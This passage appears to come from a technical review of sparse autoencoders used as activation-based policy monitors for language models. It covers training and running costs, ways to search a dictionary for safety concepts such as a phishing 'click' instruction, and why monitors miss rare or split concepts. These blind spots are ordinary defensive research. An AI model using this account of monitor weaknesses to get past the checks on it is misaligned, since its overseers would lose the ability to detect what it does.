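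Gemma Scope 2 needed about five times as much storage, approximately 110 petabytes according to McDougall and colleagues, who trained more than a trillion parameters in total. The basic set for Gemma 3 27B covers three sites in each of the model's 62 layers, with two widths and two values of L0 at each site. That makes 744 SAEs, and the chat version of the model needs another 744.

McDougall and colleagues put part of their effort into dictionaries that cover several layers at once, which researchers use to trace how a model builds up an answer. In one such design, a feature read at one layer helps to reconstruct the output of that layer and every later one. A 26-layer model needs decoder weights for 351 pairs of layers under this design, compared with 26 sets for separate dictionaries. They trained it only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, and it is unnecessary for a policy monitor that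 reads one layer.

He et al., who were also building a suite, at Alibaba, likewise call SAE training "computationally expensive". They used 14 Nvidia H20-3e GPUs. Their settings for Qwen3-1.7B imply 336 dictionaries for that model alone, one for each combination of 28 layers, three sites, two widths and two values of L0. When they published, they had covered only the residual stream in layers 0 to 8 of the larger Qwen3-8B, and they promised the rest later.

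Academic groups train SAEs with much less compute. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs in about 114 hours on two Nvidia A800 GPUs. Each SAE had 16,384 features and was trained on about 500 million tokens.

| Model | SAEs | Hours on two GPUs | GPU-hours per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 30 | 17 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 30 | 37 | 2.5 |
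| Gemma 2 9B | 30 | 60 | 4.0 |

At the assumed price, all 90 dictionaries would cost about $460. The finished dictionaries took up less than 30 GB of disk space. Memory was a tighter constraint, since the runs on Gemma 2 9B needed up to 70 GB, more than most consumer graphics cards have.

Wang and colleagues trained their SAEs on Gemma 2 2B in about a tenth of the GPU time that Korznikov and colleagues needed for the same layer of the same model and the same number of tokens. The dictionaries from Wang and colleagues were 4.5 times narrower, which explains part of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from sharing activations among SAEs. If each of their 30 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B had needed its own pass through the lower half of the model, those passes alone would have used the full theoretical capacity of two A800s for 60 hours, so the SAEs must have been trained on the same activations,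 at least in large groups.

### What happens as dictionaries get wider

In the formula, training compute is proportional to width M only if the number of tokens stays fixed. Gao and colleagues (2024) measured how many tokens it takes for an SAE's reconstruction error to stop improving, and found that the number grew roughly as M^0.6 for GPT-2 small and M^0.65 for GPT-4. Compute per token is also proportional to width, so the total for GPT-4 grows roughly as M^1.65. Doubling the width then takes about three times as much compute, and a tenfold increase takes about 45 times as much.

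This pattern must eventually break, as Gao and colleagues point out, because the number of tokens grows more slowly than the number of features, leaving fewer and fewer training examples per feature. They also suggest that in practice researchers should stop training somewhat before full convergence.

Dictionaries for larger language models take more compute to train. With the same number of active features, bigger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and adding width reduced their error less. These scaling laws describe reconstruction error, and covering rare concepts may take more compute than they predict.

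The largest run in that project trained one dictionary at one layer, with 16 million features and 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. OpenAI has not published the size of those activations, but the formula gives about 8 × 10²¹ operations for every 1,000 numbers in each activation. That is 8,000 times the compute used to train the Gemma SAE, and the total is higher because each GPT-4 activation contains thousands of numbers.

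Dead features can waste much of this money. Gao and colleagues cite an SAE trained by Templeton and colleagues in which only 12 million of the 34 million features were alive. The precautions described earlier are therefore among the most cost-effective steps in SAE training.

Searching for good settings can also be expensive, since each attempt is another training run. Gao and colleagues tested learning rates on small dictionaries and extrapolated to avoid repeating the search at full size. The largest learning rate that converged was inversely proportional to the square root of the dictionary's width, so a dictionary four times as wide needs about half the learning rate.

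### The cost of running a monitor

A monitor that only reads activations has no need for the decoder. It needs the encoder, or the part of the encoder that computes the features in the policy. These are the costs for the Gemma example:

| What runs | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| A linear probe (2d) | 4,608 |
| One JumpReLU feature (2d) | 4,608 |
| 100 JumpReLU features | about 461,000 |
| The full encoder (2dM) | 340 million |
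| The language model (2N) | 4 billion |

Running the full encoder adds about 8% to the language model's compute. With a million features, the encoder would use more compute than the model. But an operator who has already picked the features rarely needs the full encoder, because each JumpReLU feature can be computed on its own with the same compute as a probe. Each feature also takes about 5 KB of memory at 16-bit precision, compared with 340 MB for the full encoder.

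This shortcut also works for ReLU features and for BatchTopK features with a fixed threshold. It fails for TopK, where the monitor can't tell whether a feature fires without computing all the others. An operator could replace the TopK rule with a fixed threshold after training, but Gao and colleagues found that this reconstructed activations as well as TopK only when it left no more features active than in training. It's safer to check a monitor's new threshold on labelled examples.

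Changing activations adds little time too. Park and colleagues timed an intervention that removes a direction from the activation at one layer. Over 50 examples of 128 generated tokens each, the model took 3.09 seconds per example with the intervention and 3.13 seconds without it. The intervention can't have made the model faster, so the difference is noise, and any real delay was too small to detect.

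*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives up this advantage by removing the encoder and searching for the best set of feature values separately for every activation. Agreement between training runs improved by 17.6% for the features' directions and 35.9% for their values, compared with the average of six SAE designs. That could save researchers some of the cost of training several seeds.

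However, the search repeats many small corrections, and each takes about 4dM operations, twice as many as a full encoder pass. It also sets all the feature values jointly, so an operator can't read a single feature with as little computation as a probe needs. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary encoder exists to avoid this kind of computation. Their method looks better suited to research than to checking every token in live traffic.

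### Ways to spend less

Using a dictionary that someone else has trained saves the most. Besides the two Gemma suites, He and colleagues list Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen-Scope, for the base versions of Qwen3. Their own suite covers the chat versions of Qwen3, but at publication they had only promised to release the weights "in the coming months".

A published dictionary is free, but somebody else chose the model, the layer, the text and the width. A company that has fine-tuned its own version of Llama should check how well the published SAE reconstructs that model's activations before relying on any feature. Even so, trying a published suite first is almost always right. If it contains a good feature for "directing someone to click", the operator pays nothing for training, and if it doesn't, the operator has lost a day or two.

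For anyone who does have to train dictionaries, the next thing to try is sharing activations between runs. Training 30 dictionaries of 16,384 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 500 million tokens each, takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ operations if every run collects its own activations. If all 30 share one pass through the model, the total falls to 7.8 × 10¹⁸, a saving of nearly 80%. Sharing doesn't make the dictionaries worse, but the developer needs enough memory to train them side by side or enough disk space to keep the activations.

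**Sparse kernels** are GPU routines that skip multiplications by zero. If 50 of 73,728 features are active, the decoder needs fewer than 0.1% of its directions for that token. Sparse kernels also skip most of the work of adjusting the weights, because inactive features get no update. The encoder still has to score every feature, which takes about a sixth of the original training compute.

In the Gemma example, skipping zeros would cut the total bill by at most about 40%, since collecting the activations costs as much as before. Real savings will be smaller because GPUs handle scattered memory access badly. The benefit is greater for dictionaries that span many layers. McDougall and colleagues report that sparse kernels made their compute grow roughly linearly with the number of layers instead of quadratically. Skipping zeros doesn't change the result, so the dictionary's quality stays the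 same.

**Mixture-of-experts SAEs** split the dictionary into groups and send each activation to one of them. In one such design, the Switch SAE, a small router chooses the group. With 16 groups, the encoder in the Gemma example would need about 21 million operations per token instead of 340 million, and the router would add 74,000. Gao and colleagues recommended the mixture-of-experts approach in 2024 as a way to make much larger dictionaries practical.

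For a policy monitor, though, the split creates a problem. If the router sends emails to one group and chat messages to another, each group needs its own feature for "directing someone to click", and the operator has to find both. Even if fitting the SAE took no compute, the total for Gemma would fall only by half, because the model still has to read the text. Sparse kernels and mixtures of experts both reduce the compute for fitting, so their savings can't simply be added together.

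**Starting from an existing dictionary** can shorten training. The chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 began as copies of the pretraining ones. McDougall and colleagues say this sped up convergence and made the sparsity easier to control, but they give no figure for the saving. They also cite earlier work at Google suggesting that few features need replacing when a base model's dictionary is reused for its chat version. However, a concept that the model learned only in chat training could easily be among those few.

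The same trick works across layers. When McDougall and colleagues first built multi-layer dictionaries by joining single-layer ones, many features were duplicates, because features in different layers represented roughly the same concept. They solved this by going through the layers in order and skipping features that closely matched ones they had already chosen. The features they copied had changed only moderately by the end of training.

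These duplicates suggest that a dictionary for one layer would be a good starting point for the next, or that one dictionary could serve a group of neighbouring layers. Grouping layers in pairs would halve the number of dictionaries in a suite. But McDougall and colleagues still list matching features across adjacent layers as an open problem, and a shared dictionary is a compromise between layers that represent a concept slightly differently. Grouping also doesn't help someone who needs a monitor at only one layer.

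**Short end-to-end fine-tuning** is a less expensive way to get features that affect the model's predictions than end-to-end training from the start. End-to-end training runs the rest of the model on both the original and the reconstructed activation, then passes gradients back to the SAE. In the Gemma example, this takes about 10 billion operations per token, compared with 4 billion for ordinary training. Using it only for the last 5% of the tokens would increase total compute by about 8%, rather than 150%. A monitor that only reads activations usually doesn't need this step.

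**Training on fewer tokens** reduces the compute needed both to collect activations and to train the SAE. Korznikov et al. and Wang et al. used 500 million tokens per SAE, a sixteenth of what Gemma Scope usually used. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) used only 1.5 million tokens of educational web text. Training ran for 20,000 steps with batches of 2,048 to 4,096 activations, so it must have used each activation between 27 and 55 times. With this much reuse, collecting activations takes very little compute, but the SAE still has to process 41 to 82 million activations, counting repeats.

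Such a small sample is risky for policy work. A concept that appears on one token in a million would turn up once or twice in 1.5 million tokens, and training on the same phishing email 50 times doesn't provide the variety of 50 different ones.

It's also hard to tell when a cheaper run has stopped too early. Korznikov and colleagues found that the training loss levels off early, while the features' directions are still close to their random starting values. SAEs whose directions stay that close can score nearly as well as fully trained ones, so a flat loss curve and a decent score are weak evidence that training has finished.

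Gao and colleagues found that the best single feature for each of their labelled classification tasks kept improving throughout the training of their GPT-4 dictionaries, even though nothing in the training rewarded it. Stopping early would have produced worse features for those tasks. A developer who wants to save tokens should run a similar test during training, using labelled examples of the policy's own concepts. If the best feature for "directing someone to click" stops improving halfway through, the second half of the run is probably a waste of money.

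### Who can call it expensive

A team with one open model of up to about 10 billion parameters and one policy to enforce can train a single dictionary for tens of dollars of compute, and can run a reasonable search over widths and sparsity levels for a few hundred. The salary of the engineer who sets it up will cost more than the compute, and labelling the features may too. Rozenfeld and colleagues are wrong if they meant that such a team can't afford to train an SAE.

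They are right if the comparison is with a probe, which needs about 500 times less compute in the worked example. But the probe saves only about $24 per dictionary, so cost shouldn't determine which method to use.

Full suites are expensive. McDougall and colleagues, who built the largest one, say that suites remain "costly compared to techniques such as steering vectors" or probing. (A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to an activation to change the model's behaviour.) But someone enforcing a policy needs only one dictionary, at the layer where probes work best, to find out whether SAEs help.

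For a company that trains its own frontier model, however, a dictionary with millions of features for a very large model is a serious project, though it would still cost a small fraction of what the model did. Park and colleagues warn that operators may have to find and validate their features again after a model update or a change in traffic. A company that updates its model every month could therefore face this expense twelve times a year, while its probes would need only a fresh pass over the labelled examples it already has.

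Customers who reach a model only through its provider's interface usually can't see its activations, so they can't train an SAE or a probe on them, whatever their budget. They have to rely on the provider or check the text itself.

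## Searching a dictionary for a named safety concept

Training produces features that are numbered but not named. The Gemma dictionary from the cost example has 73,728 features, with no record of which one, if any, represents "directing someone to click".

Researchers search a dictionary for a concept in four ways. They have a language model label the features and then search the labels. They compare how features respond to examples with and without the concept. They fit a classifier limited to a few features. They also change a feature's value to see whether the output changes as expected. A careful search combines all four.

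### Labels, and what they cost

Automatic labelling gives each feature a short description, and the developer can search thousands of these for "phishing" or "web links".

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built an open-source pipeline for labelling and scoring features and published its costs in July 2024. Processing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000, mostly because they scored labels by simulation. That test, which Cunningham and colleagues used, requires a prediction for every token. In EleutherAI's cheaper test, detection, a model reads the label and picks which of several passages activate the feature.

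Scaled down to the Gemma dictionary, the prices are:

| Job | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the labels | $12 | $251 |
| Detection, 5 passages per feature | $9 | $187 |
| Detection, 70 passages per feature | $129 | $2,620 |
| Simulation, 5 passages per feature | $347 | $7,080 |

EleutherAI quotes prices for five passages, but used 70 in its own detection tests. With the stronger model, the labels cost ten times as much as the $24 of compute that trained the dictionary, and scoring them properly costs a hundred times as much. Newer models have different prices, but detection will stay far cheaper than simulation because it uses far fewer tokens.

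A feature's label can be too broad or too narrow. If a feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow. EleutherAI found that labels were too narrow when the labelling model was given only the strongest activations, and that sampling evenly across weak and strong ones worked better.

Even a perfect label is weak evidence of recall, because the labelling model receives only text on which the feature fired, and none of the phishing emails it missed. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) offers a partial check. A language model reads 15 passages that activate a feature and writes 10 similar ones, and the score is the share of new passages that also activate it. Some features that are easy to interpret score poorly. In early trials, adding the feature's label to the prompt made the new passages less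 likely to activate it, so the labels may have been misleading the model. But this test also starts from text that activates the feature, so it can't reveal a whole type of phishing email on which the feature never fires.

Some features can't be understood from the text that activates them. EleutherAI describes one that fires on unrelated function words and punctuation but makes the model more likely to write "she" or "her". The labelling model identified this effect only after it was given the next words the feature promotes. A feature that makes the model more likely to write a click instruction could easily be labelled "punctuation", and a keyword search would miss it.

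### Ranking features on paired examples

Ranking starts from the policy's concept instead of the passages that activate a feature most strongly. The developer runs texts with and without the concept through the model and the SAE, then looks for features that activate differently on the two sets. Someone has to decide which texts contain the concept, so this search is supervised even though the SAE's training was not. The small classifier described below is also supervised.

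Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, use this method to choose between dictionaries as well as features. They had a language model rewrite each unsafe query so that it lost the unsafe concept and kept everything else. In one pair, an image prompt asking for "revealing" clothing becomes a request for modest attire. For each feature, they computed

difference frequency = (pairs where it fires on the original but not on the rewrite) / (all pairs)

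Weng and colleagues made 10,000 pairs covering pornography, politics, violence and terror. They tested dictionaries of 20,480 features at layer 17 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and scored each dictionary by the number of features with a difference frequency above 0.25. They then labelled features in each dictionary to count those concerning safety.

| Site and features active per token | Rise in the model's prediction loss | Features above 0.25 | Safety features found |
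|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output, 20 | 0.124 | 130 | 366 |
| MLP output, 200 | 0.069 | 406 | 1,160 |
| Residual stream, 200 | 1.095 | 120 | 505 |
| MLP output, 500 | 0.048 | 215 | 775 |
| MLP output, 1,000 | 0.020 | 25 | 264 |
| MLP output, 2,000 | 0.002 | 3 | 0 |

The dictionary with the best reconstruction had no safety features. Anyone choosing a dictionary for policy work should therefore score it on pairs like these before paying for labels. The agreement between the last two columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because Weng and colleagues also used contrasting pairs to decide which features to label. The low count for the residual stream may also reflect a poorly trained SAE, since its reconstruction damaged the model's predictions far more than the others did.

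To pass Weng and colleagues' filter, a feature needs precision above 0.75 and recall above 0.2 on the pairs. Precision is the share of its activations that fall on originals rather than rewrites. A feature that barely passes fires on 20% of the texts with the concept and nearly 7% of those without it. They set the recall bar low because they expect each feature to cover one narrow part of a theme. This is reasonable for a catalogue, but it means a "safety feature" in their database could miss four cases in five.

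Filtering before labelling saves a lot of money, since even the best dictionary had only 1,160 safety features out of 20,480. Weng and colleagues also reduced the text generated during scoring by about 55%. They split each text into eight segments and had a model predict whether the feature fires in each, instead of predicting a value for every token. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the token-by-token ones. Labels from DeepSeek-R1 matched the features' real behaviour only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.33, but they did better than labels from QwQ-32B, which averaged 0.19.

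The finished database has 1,758 labelled features, and one of its case studies shows that a feature with a good label can still miss examples of the concept. Three features with labels about adult content respond to the addresses of well-known pornographic sites. They hardly fire on onlyfans.com, although the model confidently classifies the site as adult. Two of the three respond to surface patterns in web addresses, and also fire on addresses that Weng and colleagues made up.

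Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, applied ranking to a reward model, which scores responses so that developers can train a language model towards the answers people prefer. Their data was about 102,000 pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, from two safety datasets. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features and gave each feature the score

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

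Here h⁺ is the feature's total value over the preferred responses, h⁻ is its total over the rejected ones, and C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across all features. C prevents a feature from ranking at the top because of a few chance activations, but it can also give a low rank to a rare feature that is real. In an invented example where C is 200, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.33, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores 0.01, though both have a three-to-one ratio. A policy's concepts are often rare, so the developer should choose examples in which those concepts are common.

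GPT-4o then rated the top features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and Shi, Xie and colleagues kept the 32 that scored 5. On a sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave identical scores more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points. The top 100 features by contrast score received much higher ratings than 100 random ones.

A better test is whether the 32 features can identify the pairs from which the reward model learns about safety. Shi, Xie and colleagues used the features to pick 5% of the pairs, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs, and retrained the smaller of their two reward models. Its safety score fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while its score on ordinary chat rose slightly. When they swapped the responses in a random 5% of pairs instead, the safety score was 92.8. As a group, the features track something about safety in this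 dataset.

Individual features are harder to use. GPT-4o described the top-ranked one as capturing content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but its contrast score is +0.59, which means it is more active on the preferred responses. An operator who relied on that description to build an alarm for harmful content would get false alarms when the model behaves well. A likely reason is that good refusals often name the harm they are refusing.

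### Combining a few features

If no single feature covers the concept, the developer can fit a classifier to a handful of them:

flag if w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ + c > t

The usual method, sparse probing, picks the k features whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples, then learns their weights from the same labels. Korznikov and colleagues tested it on Gemma 2 2B, using concepts such as professions, languages and news topics. Accuracy averaged 0.72 with one feature and 0.85 with five, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. This suggests that an operator who insists on one feature per concept gives up a lot of accuracy.

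Keeping k small also lets a person inspect the result. They can read five labels and notice that one is about web links in general. If k grows to several hundred, the classifier is close to an ordinary linear probe with an SAE in front of it.

### Changing a feature and watching the output

All of these methods find features that occur together with the concept. Changing a feature's value shows whether the model uses it. For example, the developer might set the feature to zero while the model drafts a phishing email, then check whether the click instruction disappears. Someone has to say in advance what change to expect and then judge the outputs, so this step also needs human judgment or a trusted classifier.

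A feature's high rank in the earlier steps is a poor guide to what will happen when the feature is changed. In an example from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Setting the top-ranked feature for this task to zero barely changed that probability, while zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. Guo, Li and Chen picked this example after seeing their results, but they found the same mismatch between rank and effect across four model-SAE pairs.

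They recommend estimating the effect from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each number in the activation changed slightly. For a feature with value f and direction d, setting it to zero at one token should change the output by about

−f × (d · gradient)

The developer can estimate the effect of every feature in the dictionary from the gradient, which takes one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues found that, when zeroing a feature had any effect, these estimates got the direction of the effect right 91–97% of the time. Predictions from a regression on the feature's natural activations were right only 17–35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The gradient describes only the effects of small changes, so the developer should still make the actual change to the few features that matter and measure the result.

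*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* adds a score for how easy it is to interpret the effects of changing a feature. This could help find features like the pronoun feature, whose inputs look meaningless.

A monitor that only reads activations doesn't need this step. Passing it also doesn't establish recall, because a feature can control the click instruction in one email and be inactive in the next.

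### Matches that arise by chance

The best match among 73,728 features will look good even if none of them is related to the concept. If a developer tests each one at the 1% significance level, about 737 unrelated features will pass by chance.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapts a statistical method to control the share of false discoveries. The method builds a fake copy of each feature, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but carries no extra information about the labels. A classifier then trains on the real features and the knockoffs together, and each feature gets the score

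W = |weight of the real feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

An unrelated feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features with a W below −t is therefore an estimate of how many unrelated ones have a W above t. The method picks the lowest t at which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

if the developer will accept about 10% false discoveries. On movie reviews labelled positive or negative, Enkhbayar selected 129 of 512 features from an SAE on Pythia-70M, so about 13 of them at most should be false on average.

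Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but the method doesn't support that because it limits only false discoveries, not missed ones. The guarantee also relies on treating feature values as roughly bell-shaped, which is doubtful for features that are usually zero. The biggest problem for policy work is that the method needs more examples than features, so the candidates were only the 512 most active of 32,768 features. A phishing feature that rarely fires would have been excluded.

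A simpler protection is to rank features on half of the labelled examples and measure the top-ranked ones on the other half. Enkhbayar calls checking on new data expensive and often infeasible, but for a policy with four concepts, a few hundred extra examples per concept seems affordable. The operator can also use these examples to calculate the recall figure it needs.

### What partly random dictionaries score

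Korznikov and colleagues tested how well these searches work on SAEs that could hardly have learned the model's own directions. They fixed some of each SAE's weights at random values, trained the rest as usual, and compared the results with those from ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

On a labelling test similar to detection, SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The constrained SAEs' features had sensible labels, including one for words that express kindness. On sparse probing with one feature, SAEs with completely random decoder directions scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

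In a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any common topic. Even a partly random dictionary could give a developer a feature labelled "calls to action" with 70% accuracy.

Despite these scores, the features may still be useful, and training may still improve them. Most of these baselines still trained the encoder, which is the part a monitor uses. The fairer comparison for a monitor is therefore the version with a random encoder, where training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. Its probing accuracy was 0.64 with one feature and 0.73 with five, compared with 0.72 and 0.85 for trained SAEs. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on the labelling test. Trained SAEs also did better on probing by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 comparisons across layers, models and designs.

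Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. Their synthetic experiment is more worrying for anyone who needs a particular concept, because most designs recovered fewer than a tenth of the known features. A team searching a dictionary for a concept should run the same search on random directions. If the best random direction separates the policy's examples nearly as well as the best feature, the dictionary has added little.

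### Searching for the phishing rule

The phishing rule needs detectors for creating content and for directing someone to click, grant access or give personal information. All the counts in this example are invented.

The developer begins with the click instruction and writes 400 pairs, setting half aside for testing. "Your invoice is ready. Click below to pay" becomes "Your invoice is ready. Payment is due on Friday." Some pairs should keep a web link in both versions, so that a feature for links can't pass as a feature for instructions. The developer runs the 200 ranking pairs through the dictionary, then has a language model label the top features. Four stand out:

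| Label | Fires on originals | Fires on rewrites | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text containing web links | 164 | 150 | 52% | 82% |
| The word "click" in instructions | 96 | 12 | 89% | 48% |
| Calls to action in marketing | 118 | 30 | 80% | 59% |
| Punctuation | 70 | 10 | 88% | 35% |

Searching only the labels would probably have led to the web-link feature, which is nearly useless despite having the highest recall. It would certainly have missed the punctuation feature. The other three features would pass the Safe-SAIL filter, but none is good enough on its own.

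The developer fits a classifier to those three features and tests it on the 200 pairs set aside. It catches 150 originals and wrongly flags 22 rewrites, for a recall of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 11%. The rewrites are deliberately close to the originals, so the false-alarm rate should be lower on ordinary traffic, but only a test on that traffic can show whether it is low enough. Zeroing the three features while the model drafts phishing emails reduces the share of emails containing an instruction to click from 90% to 60%. The model therefore seems to use these features, along with something else that the search hasn't found.

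The other concepts need different pairs. For personal information, "Send us your date of birth" should become "We store your date of birth securely", because the policy forbids requests for personal information but not mentions of it. For creating content, both versions can contain the same email, but the user asks the model to write it in one and summarise it in the other.

Suppose that for "directing someone to grant access", the best feature catches only 9% of the test examples, and five features together catch 20%. The developer can't tell from these results why the search failed. The concept may be missing from the dictionary or split across dozens of narrow features, or the model itself may barely distinguish requests to grant access from other requests.

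## Why the concept may be missing or only partly captured

When a search catches only 20% of requests to grant access, the dictionary may have no feature for the concept, or several features that each cover part of it. The activation may also represent the concept in a form that no single direction can express. The SAE's loss function largely determines which of these happens.

### The loss rewards common concepts

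Suppose a concept appears on a fraction p of tokens and adds a vector of length a to the activation each time. If no feature covers that vector, the reconstruction error rises by a² on those tokens. Averaged over all tokens, a dedicated feature is worth about

value of the feature ≈ p × a²

minus the sparsity penalty it incurs and minus whatever other features already reconstruct. Nothing in this formula refers to danger.

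For example, suppose advice on getting past a bank's identity check appears on one token in ten million, with a² = 4, and the name of a football club appears on one token in 100,000, with a² = 0.5. A feature for the advice lowers the average loss by 0.0000004, and a feature for the club lowers it by 0.000005, which is 12.5 times as much. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training favours the club.

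Rare concepts also have few training examples. If a concept appears at one token in ten million, a run of 500 million tokens contains about 50 examples. With batches of 4,096 tokens, about one batch in 2,400 contains an example, and the other 4,095 tokens in that batch pull the weights in other directions. Even a feature that detected the concept perfectly would activate so rarely that it might be mistaken for a dead one.

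Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept has to be in the training data to get its own feature in a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. They looked for features for particular things, such as individual chemical elements, and compared the results with how often each one appeared in the data. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features in the dictionary. Their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all.

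By this rule, the Gemma dictionary with 73,728 features should start to include concepts that appear about once in 74,000 tokens. To include a concept that appears once in ten million tokens, a dictionary would need about ten million live features. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, such a dictionary would have 46 billion parameters, about 18 times the model's own 2.6 billion. If the number of training tokens has to grow with width as Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-4, fitting the dictionary would take about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations. Judging by the earlier Gemma run, that would cost roughly $40,000 to $80,000, depending on whether fitting took half of that run's GPU time or nearly all.

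Those operations are about 11% of the compute used to train the model on 2 trillion tokens. Covering all 26 layers would take nearly three times as much compute as training the model did. Templeton and colleagues similarly expected that finding every feature in every layer of Claude would take much more compute than training it. They thought the features they had found were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set.

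A policy monitor doesn't need every feature, and the phishing rule depends on fairly common concepts. Marketing text is full of instructions to click, so that concept could easily appear more often than once in 74,000 tokens. Frequency is a bigger problem for a concept that is rare in itself, such as a step in culturing a pathogen. A dictionary can therefore cover a policy more easily when the policy is broken into common concepts, as Rozenfeld and colleagues do.

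### A test with known answers

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check an SAE against, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from a known list. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding together about 20 of them at varying strengths. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so their width and sparsity both matched the data.

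In one version, every true feature was active equally often. A true feature's direction counted as found if its dot product with one of the learned directions was above 0.8. TopK found 99.9% of the 3,200 directions, while BatchTopK found three of them. JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly as BatchTopK, yet all three had an explained variance of around 0.67.

In the more realistic version, the most common feature was active in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000. All four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

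An SAE can score well with so few correct features because some features are active far more often than others. In this setup, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%, so the loss barely changes if the SAE misses the remaining 1,800 or so. A concept that appears in one token in ten million would be about 30 times rarer than the rarest feature in the test.

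Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would be harder, because the features in their test occur independently and real ones are correlated. That isn't certain, because their test has an unusually high ratio of active features to dimensions. It has 20 in 100, whereas their Gemma SAEs used 80 to 320 in 2,304.

Choi and colleagues ran a looser version, with 60 active features in 768 dimensions, and varied the number of true features. The table shows the average similarity between the true and learned directions when every feature was equally common, with 1 being a perfect match.

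| True features | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| About 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| About 6,000 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| About 9,000 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| About 12,000 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Recovery was nearly perfect with 3,000 features but had collapsed by 12,000. It also fell when some features were much more common than others. TopK did worse than plain ReLU here, although it did best in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues. They regard that result as an artefact of their simplified setup, because TopK had no such advantage on real activations. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem just by picking the design that did best on a synthetic test.

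### What the theory guarantees

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out when an SAE recovers the true feature values exactly. They analysed a simplified SAE with no biases and no sparsity penalty, whose encoder reuses the decoder's directions. They proved that it recovers the true values under these conditions:

- The dictionary has at least as many features as the model.
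- No two of the model's feature directions have a positive dot product.
- The features are so rare that almost no activation contains more than one.

If the dictionary has exactly as many features as the model, the solution is also unique, apart from the order of the features.

Language models don't meet the condition on rarity, since SAEs usually need tens or hundreds of features per token. When several features are active, an SAE can have every direction right and still report the wrong values. Cui and colleagues give a numerical example, to which the following invented concepts can be attached. A model represents "drafting an email" along one axis, and it uses opposite ends of another axis for "click this" and "don't click this". It drafts the sentence "Ignore the old link and click this one":

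| Concept | True value | Value the SAE reports |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting an email | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Click this | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Don't click this | 0.8 | 0 |

The two opposite concepts mostly cancel, which leaves 0.2 on their shared axis. The SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the strongest concept now looks weaker than the email. A linear probe couldn't recover the missing values either, because the cancellation happened inside the language model.

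These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The equal-frequency test had 20 features active at once, and TopK still found nearly every direction. However, an SAE can find a direction and still estimate its value poorly. In Choi and colleagues' easiest setting, the ReLU SAE's directions were almost perfect, but its feature values had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Searching for the best values separately for each activation raised the correlation to 0.975, so most of the error came from the encoder. A monitor relies on the encoder, so its readings would contain the same error.

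*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the frequency argument a more formal basis. It assumes that every activation is a sum of a limited number of feature directions. If so, a dictionary too small to hold every feature still recovers the most common ones, and adds rarer ones as it gets wider. The result requires a suitable L0, and for each pair of features, some texts must contain one without the other. The paper also proves a modified version for cases where one feature implies another. If the theory is right, a concept's chance of getting a feature depends on how common the concept is in the training text, which a policy team can measure before training an autoencoder.

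### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary can contain everything needed to detect a concept and still have no single feature that detects it. One cause is feature splitting. Suppose newsletters contain "click the button below" and account notices contain "follow this link to confirm". The activations for the two phrases have a shared part, and each also has a part of its own. A single general feature would reconstruct only the shared part, whereas two specialised features would reconstruct both parts with only one feature active at a time. The specialised features therefore give a lower loss if the dictionary is wide enough to include them.

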